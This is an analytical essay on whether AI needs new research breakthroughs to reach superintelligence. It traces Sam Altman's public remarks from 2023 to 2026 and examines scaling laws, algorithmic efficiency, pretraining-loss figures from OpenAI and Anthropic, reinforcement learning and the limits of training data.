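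Compute-equivalent gain also cannot measure a breakthrough that was necessary. A program that predicts each word only from the word before it would soon stop improving, and no amount of compute would let it match a transformer, so the transformer's gain over it would be undefined, or informally infinite. Wherever these studies report a finite gain, the old method could have matched the new one, at least on paper, with more compute. The studies are therefore good evidence that breakthroughs helped, but they cannot show whether today's methods will stop improving before superintelligence.

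Past breakthroughs are also weak evidence about whether another is coming. If the transformer and reasoning both count, there were two between 2012 and 2026, or one every seven years. If breakthroughs arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years would be about 50%. But two events are too few for a reliable forecast, and far more people, with far more computers, work on AI now than in 2012. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites an older survey of progress in chess, Go and other fields, which found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

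### If new ideas had stopped in 2017

If researchers had stopped having new ideas after May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, and companies had only bought more compute, the best language model in 2026 would be somewhat worse than OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. Ho and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations, which becomes 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 2026 with fivefold growth each year. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, an LSTM (an older design) trained with that much compute would predict text about as well as a transformer trained with 4 to 9 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³.

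Even that estimate is probably too generous. The calculation extrapolates from experiments on tiny models by a factor of more than a billion, and it leaves out how long an LSTM would take to process so much text. Companies would also have had little reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on such disappointing models.

If ideas had stopped just after the transformer instead, the loss would be much smaller. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the Chinchilla correction and smaller improvements together gave about a tenfold gain by 2023. Better text might multiply that by 12 and reasoning by another 10, for a total of 1,200 if none of the gains overlapped. With compute growing fivefold a year, companies would need a little over four more years to reach the mathematical ability of 2026 models. Overlap would shorten the delay. But the delay could also be much longer, because companies might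 not have been able to use all that compute without later ideas for keeping large training runs stable.

AI would also be far behind if compute had stopped growing in 2017 and only ideas had continued to advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model of this situation, in which better algorithms improve AI only while there is enough compute to use them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 might amount to a 20-fold gain. Reinforcement learning would probably have added little, because a model that small would almost never solve a competition problem, even in 16 attempts.

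## What Altman has said about missing research ideas

Less than three months before the Davos interview, Altman did say that AI needed a research breakthrough. In November 2023 he accepted a fellowship at Cambridge on behalf of OpenAI's team and took questions from students. One student asked whether further scaling of large language models would lead to AGI. "I think we need another breakthrough," he replied. That reply, quoted with its date, would have supported the claim that TechRadar's headline suggested.

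Since then he has sounded more confident about existing methods, but in August 2025 he still talked about ideas that researchers had yet to find. How to read these remarks depends on what he was asked each time and whether he called a new idea necessary, useful or just likely.

### "Another breakthrough"

The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* prints most of the Cambridge answer. Altman compared work on language models to climbing a hill whose peak was "still pretty far away". He said the missing abilities might emerge if a company pushed the models "super far". But "within reason", a phrase he used twice, he did not expect the models to gain something he considered critical to general intelligence.

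He then switched from AGI to superintelligence and said the missing ability was discovering new physics. He thought a system that had only learned to imitate people and their writing would not be able to do this, so OpenAI would next try to work out what to add to a language model.

Altman says plainly here that a new idea is necessary. The words "within reason" make this a practical necessity, since he thought more of the same might work in principle, but only at a scale nobody would sensibly attempt.

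Two prominent critics of language models cited the remark as support for their own views. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus translated it as "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, took it to mean that scaling language models was giving diminishing returns. Marcus's version is wrong, because Altman compared work on language models to climbing a hill whose peak was still far away. LeCun's is closer, since a peak implies that the gains eventually end. But Altman's complaint was that improving language models would not lead to discoveries in physics, even if the improvement continued.

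OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, ten months later. It fits what Altman had asked for fairly well, because it was trained with reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own successes rather than only by imitating people. Altman calls this a breakthrough. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, which StationLM transcribed, he recalled thinking that OpenAI was "never going to get another one like that".

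The breakthrough Altman thought necessary in 2023 may already have happened, at least in part. His test was new physics, and the Navier–Stokes proof does not quite pass it, because the proof is new mathematics about equations that physicists use.

### Growing confidence, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, the month o1 came out, Altman published a blog post called *The Intelligence Age*, in which he argued for more chips and energy. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Three thousand days from then would be December 2032. He attributed AI's progress to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, which he said had worked and had improved predictably with scale. His forecast could hold whether or not superintelligence needs a new idea.

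He went further in January 2025, in a post about OpenAI's history. "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", he wrote, adding that he meant AGI as people had traditionally understood it. This comes close to denying that AGI needs another breakthrough, but it leaves open whether superintelligence needs one, because he described superintelligence as the company's next aim.

That May, he told the Senate Commerce Committee in written testimony that he was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. He may have allowed up to four years because he was waiting for data centres, or because he expected to solve many problems along the way, and either reason would make "know how to build" a weaker claim than it seems.

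In another blog post, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "The least-likely part of the work is behind us". He meant that the hardest scientific insights, those behind GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3, had been found, and he thought they would "take us very far". He did not say they would be enough to reach superintelligence, and he still expected useful new discoveries. He thought AI might help researchers find "better algorithms", and he called the help it already gave "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

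The only research he called necessary in that post was about safety. He suggested first solving the alignment problem, which he described as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Companies would focus on making superintelligence cheap and widely available only after that. Failing to solve alignment would be a reason not to build superintelligence, but it would not make superintelligence impossible to build.

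### The "remaining ideas"

Two months later, in a CNBC interview on 8 August 2025, Altman came closer to the headline's claim than at any time since Cambridge. AI companies were competing for researchers. Altman had said in June that Meta was promising some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and one offer in the industry reportedly passed $1 billion. CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him how small this group of researchers was and what they knew that others did not.

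Altman said a "medium-sized handful of people" could work out "a handful of algorithmic ideas" needed to reach superintelligence. "The bet, the hope is they know how to discover the remaining ideas", he said. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) contains the whole exchange.

Altman would have had no reason to talk about remaining ideas if he had thought that existing methods and more compute would be enough. The word "remaining" implies that some ideas are still missing, and he placed them on the route to superintelligence. He was speaking only two months after *The Gentle Singularity*, which suggests that he saw no conflict between the two statements. They are compatible because the least likely part of the work can be finished while several likelier parts remain.

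But he did not say that any of these ideas had to be a breakthrough. A handful of ideas that each cut the compute needed by a third would be valuable, though none would come near a tenfold gain.

The size of the offers doesn't settle this either. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, and a researcher finds a 1.2x efficiency improvement, the kind AI companies often find. The company now gets results that would otherwise have cost $12 billion, so the idea is worth about $2 billion in its first year. At that scale, even an ordinary improvement could pay for the largest offer on record.

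Altman was also partly describing other companies' strategy, and he did not fully agree with it. He told Sorkin that some of them had gone after "a few shiny names", while he thought tens or even hundreds of thousands of people were capable of the work. This suggests he did not think the problem required a rare genius.

In August 2025, Altman seems to have believed that superintelligence needed more research ideas and that people would find them fairly soon. A reader of TechRadar's headline would conclude that he thought ideas were missing and that research was stuck, but the evidence here supports only the first conclusion.

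In December 2025, on the Big Technology Podcast, Altman named memory as the next big advance. He imagined an assistant that could remember every detail of a person's life, which no human assistant could do. Engineers can get part of the way there by storing notes and searching them. Altman presented better memory as a way to make AI more useful, not as a condition for superintelligence.

### Marcus and the Stanford talk

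On 14 February 2026, Altman told students at TreeHacks, Stanford's annual hackathon, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on LSTMs.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus saw this as Altman giving in. Marcus has argued for years that scaling will not lead to AGI, and Altman had ridiculed him for it. Marcus called the remark a "significant retrenchment" from Altman's January 2025 claim. He cited it, along with Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Meta's delay of its latest model, as a sign that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling.

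The question Altman was answering makes this reading hard to accept. He had been asked which field of AI felt like OpenAI did in 2016, a little undervalued but capable of taking off suddenly. A promising long shot would be a good answer, even if AI didn't need it. He added that models were finally smart enough to help with the search.

According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he also told the same audience, "If you are a sophomore now, you will graduate into a world with AGI". A second-year student in February 2026 would normally graduate in spring 2028. Altman did not make that forecast conditional on anyone finding the architecture. He described OpenAI's history as a victory for scaling, an idea that had been "incredibly unpopular" when the company's founders took it up.

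Altman called a new architecture likely and very useful, but Marcus's headline presented it as necessary. Marcus also makes Altman's retreat look bigger than it was by quoting him as saying in January 2025 that "We now know" how to build AGI, when Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew.

Marcus has a point about the size of the gain. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the transformer at 2023 compute levels, a second gain of that size would equal a little over three and a half years of growth in compute. Someone who expects such a discovery cannot think that today's design is close to the best possible, but in January 2025 Altman had written as if the method were settled. Still, this estimate implies that a company without the new architecture would reach superintelligence a few years late, while Marcus's argument needs the stronger claim that it would never get there.

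In another Stanford talk later in 2026, Altman said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided to me", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He was responding to critics such as LeCun, who has called these models a dead end. He cited as evidence an OpenAI model that had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture.

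In the same talk he conceded that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring good judgement. This is a large exception because his proposed test for superintelligence, running a country or a major company, consists of such tasks. He did not say whether he expected scaling or a new idea to fix the weakness.

### July and August 2026

By the summer he was talking mostly about physical limits. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast, released on 26 July. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a doubtful outside expert, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who said AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that this had not happened.

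The host asked Altman what his biggest bottleneck would be if growth were to continue without limit. He named transistors first and then electricity, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese translation, *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. He also urged founders to assume that scaling laws would hold and to plan products that would become possible in two to four years. He did not list missing ideas as a bottleneck, but this is weak evidence that he thought none were missing, since the question was about continuing to scale. His answer has some relevance to his Davos remark, because two and a half years after making it he ranked power second to chips.

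On the July podcast where he called AGI very close, Altman also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was already near the threshold. 龙 also reports that, in a rare moment of doubt, Altman acknowledged he might be too confident about the models OpenAI was about to release.

TechRadar published its "reality check" on 20 August. Three days later the interviewer David Senra released a long conversation in which Altman discussed why AI had changed daily life so slowly. According to the summary in Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman said the technology was largely in place, but companies and people were slow to change their habits, and AI systems still had too little information about their users' work. As an example, he said he still handled email by copying and pasting, although OpenAI's own agent could have done it for him.

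On 26 August TIME published Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), based on extensive interviews with the company's leaders. Latent Space's estimate of AGI by December came from these interviews. Altman was thus linked to a forecast of AGI in about four months within a week of a headline that presented him as lowering expectations.

He could still have believed that existing methods would reach AGI by December and stop short of superintelligence, but none of his reported remarks from that month suggest this.

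### From forecasts to limits

In the autumn, his public remarks turned to whether OpenAI should move as fast as it could. Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, introduced an interview with him on 3 September by reporting that powerful voices in AI expected "even more ominous AI behavior" within weeks or months. Later that month, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

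On a16z's podcast of 6 December, Altman was asked about a plan to make AI companies release their models to the public before using them for automated research. He said it mattered more to limit "how fast and how far" recursive self-improvement "is allowed to go". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that his confidence that full self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had reached this conclusion with regret.

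OpenAI had suggested a form for the limit earlier that week. The Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026) describes a cap on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) that OpenAI would link to safety tests and to the gap between the model's intelligence and people's. Altman did not want the cap to be permanent, because he expected people to become smarter too. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wants the AI companies to agree on common limits, and he said on the podcast that OpenAI was already talking to others.

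Altman now treats AI far smarter than people as something that will come unless companies hold it back, which is almost the reverse of what the headline suggested. He could still believe that new ideas are needed, because he may expect AI systems to find plenty of them.

Altman also described large groups of agents working on one problem as a new dimension of scaling. This could equally count as a new idea, since someone had to work out how 10,000 agents could share their results. His confidence in "scaling" is easier to defend when the word covers such inventions, and a sceptic who says scaling alone will fail may mean something narrower by it.

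Altman predicted that the next generation of models would produce previously impossible inventions, given enormous compute and a feedback loop that tests each attempt. In mathematics, a computer can provide that loop. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), another translation of the podcast, he says he does not know how much progress will slow down when the loop has to run through the physical world, and that biologists and other experts have given him very different predictions. A shortage of experimental data could therefore hold AI back even if no research idea were missing.

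### What his forecasts are worth

Altman sees OpenAI's models before the public does, so his forecasts for the next few months deserve attention. He has no such advantage in judging whether today's methods lead to superintelligence, because nobody has yet trained the models that would show it. Even his view of the near future is limited. In December, after using OpenAI's latest internal models, he said that people's intuitions about what models can do are often wrong, and that in January hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had foreseen the year's results.

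Altman has an incentive to be optimistic about scaling, because investors would be less willing to finance OpenAI if he told them that bigger data centres might not produce much better AI. The Stanford Daily cites a September 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI expected to burn through about $115 billion by 2029. Altman told the students that investors would gladly finance a company that could "spend a billion dollars this year to make three billion next year".

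For this reason his admissions that ideas are missing count for more than his assurances that scaling works. But the admissions are also partly self-interested. In Cambridge and at Stanford he was speaking to students whom OpenAI might want to hire, and an unsolved problem is a better recruiting pitch than a solved one. Talk of "remaining ideas" also helps justify what AI companies pay their researchers. His call for limits is harder to judge. Limits would slow OpenAI down, but they would also restrain its rivals, and warning that its products are powerful also advertises them.

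His record is mixed:

| When | What he expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 would quickly upend the software industry | Wrong, as he admitted in August 2026 |
| November 2023 | AGI would need a breakthrough beyond larger language models | Partly borne out, if reasoning models count |
| January 2024 | The new energy for AI would not come from burning carbon | Wrong |
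| June 2025 | AI would probably produce novel insights in 2026 | Right |
| June 2025 | Robots might do real-world tasks in 2027 | Not yet due |
| August 2026 | OpenAI would have AGI internally by December | Depends on the definition |

Altman's forecast about novel insights was good. He made it more than a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, when many mathematicians still thought AI lacked the necessary creativity. When he has been wrong about technology, he has mostly been too cautious. He told Relentless that he had badly underestimated how much compute AI would need, and after each big advance he doubted that OpenAI would be so lucky again.

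He has done worse at predicting how the rest of the world would respond, and has been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. He overestimated how fast businesses would change the way they work. But in early 2025 OpenAI feared that its revenue would not keep up with its spending on compute, and it started several side businesses in case it didn't. Revenue then grew faster than anyone in the industry had expected.

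Altman's dates for AGI have moved earlier, from January 2029 at the latest, to the spring of 2028, to December 2026. This is better than repeatedly postponing the event, as forecasters often do. But OpenAI would be judging whether its own system qualifies as AGI, a term Altman himself calls very poorly defined. "Singularity" is an even looser term. He said the world was "in" it in July and "on the eve" of it in December, and no measurement could show which was right.

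Six forecasts are too few to show how reliable Altman is, and none of them tests a claim about superintelligence. The perplexity figures OpenAI has begun to publish are more useful than any of his predictions, because outside researchers can check them for signs that larger models are improving more slowly.

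## How far more computing power and data can go

The argument that superintelligence needs no new idea is that models have improved predictably as companies trained them with more compute, and that companies need only money and construction to keep adding it. If the trend continues for long enough, models will far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that models get predictably better at almost every mental skill researchers can measure as companies add compute and training tasks. He thought that if this continued, which he did not consider certain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he announced on 30 November that Anthropic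 would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. This suggests he still expects more progress, since he would have little reason to delay the model for safety if he expected it to disappoint.

Brockman was blunter in an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". But when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

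Amodei and Brockman both hold that the present approach will be enough if researchers keep improving it in ordinary ways. Somebody has to design Amodei's training tasks, and Brockman said OpenAI still had "further science and research" to do. Their position is weaker than saying that scaling alone will be enough, but they still deny that AI needs a breakthrough.

### What the scaling law predicts

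Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and zero if it always gave it 100%.

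The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can be sure what follows "I really like". A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the results of real training runs.

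Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.08 and the text term is 0.16. The predicted loss is about 1.94, of which only about 0.25 is reducible.

One way to halve the reducible part is to halve both terms. Halving A/N^a means multiplying N by 2^(1/a), and halving B/D^b means multiplying D by 2^(1/b). Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so it grows by roughly the product of these two factors. If a company had already found the best balance between model size and amount of training text, this is also the way that uses the least compute.

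Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit makes extra text more useful:

| To halve the reducible loss | Original fit | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for size, a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for text, b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Increase in model size | 7.7 times | 7.3 times |
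| Increase in text | 11.9 times | 6.7 times |
| Increase in compute | 91 times | 49 times |

Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, an increase that large takes 2.4 to 2.8 years, and the next halving takes just as long. For Chinchilla, the first halving would lower the total loss by only about 6%, even under the more generous original fit.

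Researchers have confirmed this predictability, but only over a limited range. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, then used it to plan Chinchilla, which is about four times as large. Two more halvings would need a model more than 50 times the size of Chinchilla. The formula also assumes that a company has enough new text of similar quality.

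### Intelligence as a logarithm

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that "The intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. By resources he mainly meant training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input is multiplied by ten, so going from 10 units of compute to 100 would add as much intelligence as going from 1 to 10, but would take ten times as much additional compute.

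Altman's rule does not follow directly from the scaling law. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. If that loss starts at 0.25, the first increase lowers it by about 0.07, the second by 0.05 and the third by less than 0.04. Altman's rule matches the formula only if each 30% cut adds the same amount of intelligence, however small the remaining loss is. That is an assumption about what intelligence is, and experiments on loss cannot establish it.

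Progress has been steady despite logarithmic returns because companies have multiplied their compute every year. If compute grows fivefold annually, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, but it will rise more slowly once compute growth slows. Altman expected investors to keep paying because he thought the economic value of steady gains in intelligence would grow faster than exponentially. His case depends on this economic forecast as much as on the scaling law.

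### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The formula covers only pretraining. Since 2024 companies have also used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. They have used large amounts, too, for running models for longer on each question people ask.

When a model uses its thinking time to make independent attempts at a problem, the benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for about 460. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts have only about a 0.01% chance of success. Reasoning models can do better by building on their earlier work, but they still need some chance of finding the right steps.

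The returns from both methods have been large. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in November and December 2026 that make it possible to compare models' pretraining loss with their later abilities. The loss here is on OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary text, so the numbers are lower than Chinchilla's. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, as 机器之心 reports them:

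| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

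The returns also seem to diminish. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased both training compute and thinking time by about another factor of ten. That increase added 6.5 points, compared with 15.5 from the introduction of reasoning with o1. Two steps are too few to fit a curve, but they are consistent with logarithmic returns after a new method's initial jump.

Open models allow a better estimate because outsiders can measure their loss directly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a formula that predicted a model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half the progress (plausibly 35% to 75%) therefore came from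 something other than better pretraining.

The best scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen about twice as fast since reasoning models appeared as they did before. But progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, part of the gain is specific to the kinds of task companies train on, which makes it less likely that the gain will spread to every intellectual field.

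The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's pace was roughly steady before and after that one change. nostalgebraist suspects that the changes came at different times because the companies started large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. This would fit the view that reasoning was a breakthrough that companies then scaled up.

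Scaling up reinforcement learning also added little to total training compute at first, because it made up such a small share. If it accounts for 1% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%, but if it accounts for half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. After that, further gains take about as much compute as scaling pretraining does.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

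*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep these figures secret because competitors can learn so much from them. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. He also points out that prediction and compression are equivalent. A program that predicts a text well can store it in less space, since it only has to record where its predictions went wrong.

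OpenAI gave the figures as log-perplexity, another name for loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. An unreleased November model had reached 0.732. These numbers look less dramatic as probabilities. GPT-4's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct next token, and the November model's to 48%.

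Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They plotted the release dates of OpenAI's models against their losses on one set of OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits make the later decline four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

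OpenAI would go from 0.732 to the range Pachocki singled out in about 2.5 to 4 months at the newer rate, or about 1.5 to 2.5 years at the older rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the chart's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured loss, and OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the earlier trend look too flat. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

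Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's results make this less worrying, at least for open models. These models' losses on code, web pages and other material correlated strongly, and the main finding held whichever loss was used.

### More compute or better methods

Scaling laws do not by themselves explain the acceleration in the 2026 record, which came after pretraining had supposedly stalled. If compute grows by the same factor every year, each increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss should fall by less each time. OpenAI must have increased its compute unusually fast, improved its methods, or both.

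The losses alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from more compute, because OpenAI has not published how much compute each model used. Raschka asked for a chart of this. The scaling exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues and the 2024 re-fit allow a rough estimate of the compute needed, although they come from ordinary text and not OpenAI's code. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761. If none of the loss were irreducible, meaning that enough compute and data could remove all of it, about three times the compute would explain the fall. If 0.5 were irreducible, it would take 11 to 17 times as much, and if 0.6 were, 34 to 60 times. More compute could plausibly explain the whole fall if only three times as much was needed, but much less of it if 60 times was needed.

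A forum commenter, gw (2026), offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then released the accumulated progress in quick succession. This fits well with Brockman's statement to Kantrowitz that a new base model, code-named Spud, contained "maybe two years worth of research". If gw is right, the sevenfold acceleration is mostly catching up and will not last. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the older rate.

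Anthropic's figures are better evidence for the importance of methods. Kaplan (2026) published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws that Chinchilla corrected. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The recent fall was about twice as fast as the earlier one. The two companies used different test data, so only the trends are comparable.

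Anthropic has trained its models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for treating a model as frontier AI. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capabilities.

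Better methods act like extra compute in the scaling law. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about four times as efficient each year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that would be equivalent to compute growing 20-fold each year, and the reducible loss would halve every 16 to 18 months.

The two causes are also hard to separate because many new designs, like the transformer, help more at larger scales, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company needs both the new design and the additional compute to get the full gain.

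The 2026 record is therefore poor evidence that scaling is enough, if scaling means keeping much the same method. It better supports what Amodei and Brockman argue. Two years of accumulated research sounds like many improvements, and neither company has attributed its falling loss to a single idea comparable to the transformer.

### Whether lower loss means greater ability

The scaling law predicts loss, but people want models for their capabilities, and lower loss doesn't always mean greater capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. More awkwardly for supporters of scaling, the loss of OpenAI's models began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026 without a matching change in the main capability indexes. According to Techkoll, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long series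 of output tokens. Training that improves this skill could raise benchmark scores while leaving loss almost unchanged.

Part of the difficulty is that loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose only one token in a thousand requires real reasoning, such as the answer at the end of a proof. If a model's probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 50%, it has become far more capable, but its loss falls by only about 0.004. OpenAI's loss used to fall that much every two months. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could also lower the loss by the same amount.

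Supporters can reply that over long periods, loss falls as ability rises. In Ivanov's data, loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in capability scores. Kaplan, who doubts that loss should be the basis for limits on AI, still calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss and a much higher score than any of OpenAI's 2025 models in the comparison.

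This reply supports the claim that larger models will be better, but the argument also requires them to become superintelligent, and nobody knows what loss that would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a useful test because outsiders can check it soon, but "transformative capabilities" is too vague to count as a forecast of superintelligence.

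A capability index does not solve the problem. A model can gain points by improving at tasks with clear answers, and no score marks the level at which it would outdo the best scientists, lawyers and presidents. The trend might continue smoothly even if the index doesn't measure every ability that superintelligence requires.

### How much text is left

By the scaling law, each halving of the reducible loss takes 7 to 12 times as much text, depending on how the law is fitted. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the first halving takes 9 to 17 trillion, the second 60 to 200 trillion, and the third 400 to 2,400 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. The third halving would need more than that even at the low end of its range.

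According to Patel and Han, companies already go well beyond Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, using up to 100 times that ratio for frontier models. At 100 times the ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens.

Filtering can make the supply of text more useful, but only up to a point. In 2019 the public collection closest to GPT-2's training text held about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 public collections drew on the whole internet and used trained programs to select the best material. Researchers cannot repeat that expansion. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a model trained dozens of times on the same text learns less than one trained on a larger collection of lower average quality.

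The usual answer to a shortage of training data is synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training. Patel and Han say that AI companies clearly use it widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a training dataset without making the resulting model worse. They warn that pretraining progress would stall if it cannot, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

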